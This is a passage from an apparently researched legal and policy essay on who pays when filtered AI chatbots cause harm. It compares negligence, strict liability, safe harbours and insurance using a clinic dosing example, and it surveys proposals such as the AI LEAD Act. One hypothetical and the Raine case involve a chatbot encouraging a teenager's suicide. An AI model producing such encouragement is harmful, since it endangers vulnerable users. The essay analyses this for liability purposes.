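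The duties in California's companion chatbot law are "cumulative" and do not relieve an operator of duties under any other law. The preamble to the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes likewise preserves victims' remedies under national law.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI cites crisis referrals in its defence. Adam Raine died before SB 243 took effect, but today such referrals would help an operator show that it met the law's referral requirement. They would not answer a complaint about what the chatbot wrote afterwards.

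Compliance counts for more in some places. Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it met government safety standards that were required for its sale and meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the injured person can rebut this presumption. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if the defect exists because the law required it. This defense would rarely protect the manufacturer of a defective filter, because a law that demands "adequate" safeguards does not force anyone to choose a bad one.

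Congress could also give companies much stronger protection by overriding state liability law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's state-law claims that its design was unsafe. A federal statute expressly displaced state requirements that differed from federal ones, and the approval followed a detailed federal review. None of the American laws in the table involves a comparable review of a chatbot's filter.

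Publishing a protocol, as California requires, can create a new risk. If an operator states on its website that a person reviews every high-risk conversation but nobody does, a state could treat that statement as a deceptive claim. An operator would be safer publishing only the measures it carries out, even if they are modest.

### Whether a breach proves negligence

An injured person can often use a broken safety rule as a shortcut to proving carelessness, under a doctrine called negligence per se. California presumes that a defendant was negligent if four conditions hold:

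- The defendant violated a statute or regulation.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The statute was meant to prevent that kind of event.
- The injured person belonged to the group that the statute was meant to protect.

Suppose a companion app lacks the suicide-prevention protocol that California's SB 243 requires, and a 17-year-old user in the state attempts suicide after the chatbot encourages it. The operator has violated a statute meant to prevent this kind of harm and to protect people like the teenager. But the family must still show that a protocol would probably have made a difference. If the teenager had already ignored several crisis referrals on other services, the operator would argue that one more would have changed nothing. The family would answer that a working protocol would also have blocked the encouragement.

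The operator could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. The operator might succeed if an unforeseeable outage disabled the filter for ten minutes, especially if it had set the system to stop answering when the filter failed, but not if it forgot to install a filter.

The same facts would have a weaker effect in Washington. Under a state statute, breaking a safety law is generally only evidence of negligence, which the jury may accept or reject. HB 2225 could therefore help a family persuade a jury, but it would not shift the burden to the company.

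The Ultraman case shows why courts should consider causation. The Guangzhou court relied partly on the website's failure to label its images as AI-generated, without asking whether this contributed to the infringement. The images would still have copied Ultraman if they had been labeled. The website's incomplete keyword block was much more closely connected to the infringement.

In the EU, a breach may matter more, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the product liability directive's presumption of a defect. A woman with a diagnosed psychological injury from an AI-generated nude image could argue that the AI Act's ban is such a rule, and that the provider's inadequate filter therefore made the product defective. The provider could dispute whether the ban is a product safety rule, and no court has yet decided the question.

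These requirements would do little to help the clinic's patient. No American statute in the table specifies how a clinic or its supplier must filter advice about medicines, so the patient has no statutory breach to cite and the companies cannot claim to have followed a specific filtering rule.

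## Which liability rule suits filtered systems

Suppose that everyone in the clinic example took reasonable care. The developer tested its model and filter thoroughly, and the clinic kept the recommended threshold. The filter still missed one wrong dose, and a patient is in intensive care. The argument that filtering leaves an accountability gap is about cases like this:

1. Filters lower the rate of harm.
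2. Some harm remains.
3. Each party can show that it took reasonable care, or that someone else controlled the part that failed.
4. So the victim may receive nothing.

Premise 1 is probably true, at least for harms that fit a filter's categories, and premise 2 is certain. A good filter can also make it harder for the remaining victims to sue. A court would probably find a company negligent for running a medical assistant with no filter, so victims would have a strong claim. With a good filter there are fewer victims, but a careful company may owe them nothing, so uncompensated harm may rise even though total harm falls.

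Premise 3 combines two defences of very different strength. Blaming another party rarely works against a victim. Air Canada and Aesthetify both tried it and lost, blaming the reader failed in Munich, and California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI. Reasonable care, however, is a complete defence to negligence, so if every company was careful, the patient has no negligence claim against any of them.

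The gap may be widest for false statements about public figures, for reasons Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley give in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech*. Public figures who sue must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But a model has no state of mind, its developer usually knows only that the model sometimes invents things, and a user who repeats the statement may sincerely believe it, so possibly nobody is liable.

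The conclusion therefore follows under negligence law, but not under a rule that makes companies pay for harm however careful they were. Even under negligence law, the patient may get some money from other sources, such as health insurance, which might cover the hospital bill but probably not the lost wages.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, gives the best-known argument that such gaps are real. Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns cannot reliably do either, so nobody may deserve the blame for some of its actions. None of the developer's engineers wrote the sentence about a daily dose or could have predicted it.

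Critics think this is the wrong place to look for responsibility. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible can take several forms, such as demanding an explanation or a change in behaviour. A developer can also be responsible for choosing to release a model that it knows will sometimes give wrong answers, even if it did not predict any particular answer.

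The law does not have to settle this debate, because it often makes people pay without blaming them. An employer is liable when a driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, even if the employer hired and trained the driver well. Leaving a loss with the victim because nobody was careless is a choice. Oliver Wendell Holmes defended it in *The Common Law* (1881), arguing that the state should shift a loss only for a good reason, since shifting it is expensive and does harm of its own.

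Some victims are injured through carelessness they cannot prove, perhaps because the clinic deleted its logs. They are legally entitled to compensation but do not receive it. Better access to evidence would help them, but not victims whose injuries were nobody's fault.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, because they take the blame and so protect the system and its makers. In the clinic, this person might be a nurse whom managers told to check hundreds of flagged answers between appointments.

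An experiment suggests that jurors may shift blame in a similar way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to judge invented cases, including one about a weight-loss plan and one about lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. After being told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, they divided it again among the other three.

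In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in 97 verdicts, and in 71 of these some of the AI's share then moved to the victim, the user or both. Often everyone's share grew in proportion, but in about 27% of the verdicts the victim's or user's share grew by more than that. One participant who had given the AI 15% raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the deployer's from 40% to 30%. On a $100,000 loss, that would reduce the victim's award from $90,000 to $75,000.

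These were individual answers to short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate. If the pattern holds, jurors could still follow it under AB 316, which only restricts what defendants argue. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The victim could then collect from the deployer when the user has no money. But this rule would not restore the $15,000 in the example, because the victim's own share of the fault would still reduce the award.

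Elish's idea also has limits, because the person closest to a machine sometimes has real control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Uber's safety practices were also poor, but watching the road was the driver's job. A nurse with five flagged answers a day and plenty of time to read them would be in a similar position.

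### The same filter under two rules

Economists compare liability rules by adding the cost of precautions to the cost of the harm that remains. Suppose a company that runs a medical assistant can use a strict filter, a less strict one, or none. Expected harm is the average yearly loss to victims, and the strict filter's cost includes the harm from blocking useful answers.

| Choice | Cost of filter | Expected harm | Total |
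|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard filter | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Strict filter | $7 million | $1 million | $8 million |

The standard filter has the lowest total of filter cost and remaining harm. Under Learned Hand's formula, negligence law requires this filter because spending $2 million prevents $7 million of harm. The law does not require the strict filter, which would cost another $5 million to prevent another $2 million of harm.

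A company that follows this standard spends $2 million and owes its victims nothing, so the victims bear the remaining $3 million of harm. Without a filter, they would have suffered $10 million of harm but could have recovered all of it in court. Uncompensated harm rises from zero to $3 million, as the gap argument predicts. But most people would rather avoid being poisoned than be compensated for it, so the filter is still a large improvement.

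Strict liability here means the company pays for all the harm its system causes, whether or not the system was defective. The company would pay $10 million with no filter, $5 million with the standard filter and $8 million with the strict filter. It would still choose the standard filter, but the company would bear the $3 million loss instead of the victims.

So the choice between the two rules may have little effect on how good filters are. It mainly decides who pays for the harm they miss. One argument for making the company pay is that it can spread the loss. If a million patients use the assistant, a $3 million loss comes to $3 each, whereas a single patient in intensive care could lose everything. Justice Roger Traynor made a similar argument in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a California case about an exploding bottle.

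The result changes if the company does not bear the full cost of overblocking. Suppose $4 million of the strict filter's $7 million cost falls on patients who never receive useful answers and do not sue. Under strict liability, the company would then pay $4 million with the strict filter ($3 million for overblocking and $1 million in damages) and $5 million with the standard filter. It would choose the strict filter, even though the total cost to everyone is $3 million higher. Under negligence, it would keep the standard filter. Strict liability could therefore make assistants too cautious, unless patients abandon an unhelpful assistant and the company loses their business.

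### How widely the company offers the system

Strict liability also affects how many people can use the assistant. Suppose the company could offer it to another 100,000 people, and would earn $4 from each before paying for the filter and any damages. As with the existing patients, the filter costs $2 per person and leaves $3 of harm per person.

Under negligence, the company makes $2 per person and expands. But the service is worth $4 to each of these people and costs $5, including the harm to those it injures, so the expansion does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the company would lose $1 per person and would not expand. A court applying negligence cannot easily produce this result, because it asks whether the filter was good enough and seldom asks whether the company should have offered the assistant at all.

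The example assumes that the company's earnings reflect the full value of the service. If the new users cannot afford a doctor, the assistant might be worth $8 to each of them even though they can pay only $4. Strict liability would then prevent a worthwhile expansion. Health information may often be worth more than the company earns from it, because the company earns nothing when people share it with their families.

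### When courts misjudge filters

Negligence works well only if courts can tell a good filter from a bad one. If a court wrongly decides that reasonable care doesn't require a filter, the company will save the $2 million it would have spent on one, and the victims will lose $10 million.

A court that wrongly requires the strict filter does less harm here. The company could spend $7 million to comply, or it could keep the standard filter and pay $3 million in damages, for a total of $5 million including the filter. It would choose the second option, much as it would under strict liability. But if the strict filter cost only $4.5 million, the company would buy it, and total costs would rise from $5 million to $5.5 million.

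Under strict liability, courts would not have to assess the filter this way, but they would still have to decide whether an answer caused the injury. Strict liability also depends on victims coming forward. Suppose only a quarter of the harm leads to a successful claim. Under strict liability, the company would pay $2.5 million without a filter and $2.75 million with the standard one, so it would not use the filter. Under negligence it would keep the filter, because the filter costs $2 million and claims without it would cost $2.5 million. In practice, more victims should win under strict liability because they have less to prove, but people who never learn that a chatbot's answer harmed them cannot sue under either rule.

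### When the company cannot pay

Suppose the $10 million of expected harm comes from a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion. The standard filter reduces that chance to 0.3%. The company can lose at most the $100 million it has. Without a filter, its expected payment is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. The filter alone costs $2 million, so the company is better off without it under both negligence and strict liability.

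Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the law required $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $10 million without a filter and $3 million with the standard one, and the company would buy the filter. But if the insurer cannot tell good filters from bad ones and charges everyone the same premium, the company again has no financial reason to buy a filter.

### Arguments for and against each rule

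The table assumes that the company uses the standard filter and can pay.

| Rule | Company pays | Victims bear | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2 million | $3 million | Carelessness and causation |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $0 | Causation |
| Immunity for approved safeguards | $2 million | $3 million | That the company lacked an approved safeguard, and then the usual claim |
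| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | $5 million, including the premium | $0 | Causation |

**Negligence.** *Acting with AI* (2026) defends a rule based on fault. Courts would reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned a task together and who controlled it, then assign liability accordingly. This would suit a long conversation in which both sides shaped the result. But the paper accepts that strict or product liability suits an AI system used purely as a tool, and that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no record of the interaction. The methotrexate patient asked one question and got one answer, which is much closer to using a tool.

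Negligence also requires victims to identify what went wrong inside a complicated system. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that American courts adopted strict product liability partly because consumers struggled to prove that manufacturers had been careless, and it describes true strict liability as a viable option for AI.

The law professor Gabriel Weil is the leading advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier models to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, because both activities are uncommon and remain dangerous despite precautions. He also wants larger punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to cover risks of disasters too large to insure.

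He recognises that treating software this way would be new for courts. The comparison also fits an ordinary medical assistant poorly, because chatbots are now common. Product liability is a more natural basis for the clinic patient's claim, but it usually requires a defect, and a filter that meets the economic standard may not be defective. The EU's new product liability directive also requires a defect, so it too could leave victims bearing some of the $3 million.

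Henderson and colleagues object that strict liability for AI speech could shut down a promising industry. They also warn that heavy liability for false statements might produce models that say only flattering things about people, or nothing at all, so that a chatbot might conceal true information about a sexual predator. This objection is much stronger in the doctor's case than in the patient's, since there is little value in letting a model improvise methotrexate doses. The US Constitution also limits strict liability for defamation. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on publishers who defame private people.

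Cistulli argues in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that broad liability would hurt start-ups most, and proposes duties that depend on both the risk and the company's capacity. Lighter paperwork for small companies makes sense, but a lower safety standard is harder to defend, because incorrect dosage advice from a start-up's system is as dangerous as the same advice from Google's.

**Immunity for approved safeguards.** Henderson and colleagues would base liability for AI speech on the system's design instead of anyone's state of mind. A company would be liable for false statements only if it had not followed standard practices for reducing them. If it followed an agreed list of practices, it would be protected from liability by a safe harbour. The list might require a company to correct errors that persist after a complaint, or to limit what its model says about sensitive subjects such as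 medicine. The aim is for companies to know in advance what is expected, and to be able to correct a model without creating evidence against themselves.

The main weakness of a safe harbour is that its list goes out of date. Suppose a new filter costs $2.5 million and reduces expected harm to $1 million, lowering the total from $5 million to $3.5 million. A company with immunity for the standard filter would save nothing by upgrading, so it would not spend the extra $500,000. Under strict liability, upgrading would save it $1.5 million. A list could also favour harms that are easy to count, so a company might earn immunity by blocking threats well while doing nothing about wrong doses.

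A narrower safe harbour would avoid much of this. A company with approved safeguards could be exempt from punitive damages but have to compensate people it injures. The company would still have a financial reason to improve its filter, and careful companies would face more predictable costs.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would increase the required coverage with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2025), points to nuclear power as a precedent. American reactor operators have had to carry insurance since 1957, and a shared industry fund now covers larger accidents up to a limit. Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, also up to a limit, and require them to insure against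 that liability.

Insurers, however, are excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. They have little loss data for setting premiums, and if none of them will sell the required cover, the requirement would in effect be a ban. Nuclear power is also an easier case because there are few reactors and inspectors can visit all of them. Requiring insurance from large developers seems workable, but requiring it from every clinic with a chatbot would probably need a state-backed insurer or a developer that covers its customers.

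Strict liability backed by insurance is probably the strongest option for physical injuries caused by an assistant that a company hosts, because the company has the logs, can improve the filter and can spread the cost. Reducing damages for a user's own fault would still deal with deliberate misuse. For false statements, a rule based on reasonable design and a prompt response to complaints fits better, because liability could suppress true information.

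### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems, which it would classify as products. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer:

- failure to take reasonable care in the design
- failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
- breach of an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product
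- selling a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

The act would settle whether a chatbot is a product, and would restrict contract terms that unfairly limit liability. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years. National Law Review notes that the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, which raises questions of fairness.

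Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* might also cover filters directly. It defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that makes predictions. A classifier that estimates whether text is harmful seems to qualify, so its supplier could be liable as a developer.

The act would not close the gap in the worked example, however. The two grounds that concern design require carelessness or a defect. A developer with the standard filter could defend against both by showing that the strict filter costs $5 million more and prevents only $2 million of harm. The act would make careless companies easier to sue, but the victims of careful ones would probably still bear $3 million of harm. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the act as a minimum level of protection that would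 override state law only where the two conflict, so a state might still be able to adopt a stricter rule.

Supporters see the bill as an ordinary extension of existing law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares AI to car brakes and aspirin, which product liability already covers. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That seems overstated because the bill mostly applies familiar tests, though a new federal claim would bring more lawsuits. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

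### The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the new product liability directive. The proposal would have still required fault but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output.

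In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters little to the clinic's patient, since the product liability directive covers physical injury and has similar rules on evidence. It matters more to the falsely accused doctor, because that directive does not cover harm to reputation. The proposal could have helped with any harm for which national law allows a fault-based claim, though not against a company that had done nothing wrong.

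### Newer American proposals

Several 2026 proposals concern AI agents, which take actions as well as write answers. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A clinic assistant that only answers questions might fall outside both proposals.

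Other drafts are broader. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were also discussing a duty of care in September that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. A regulator could then examine a filter before anyone was injured, which would help with the problem of companies that cannot pay damages afterwards.

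Safe harbours have supporters too. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers whose products are used by licensed professionals, but only if they publish a model card (a document on what a model does and how well) and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. It might protect the developer if a nurse relied on the wrong methotrexate dose, but not if the assistant gave that dose directly to a patient. The distinction makes some sense, because a nurse can use the published information to judge the answer and most patients cannot. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state proposals would protect companies that follow a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework tells a company how to organise its safety work, so a company could follow it and still have a poor filter.

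Liability may have more political support than detailed rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. Democrats, who take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two sides may still disagree about whether victims need new rights to sue.
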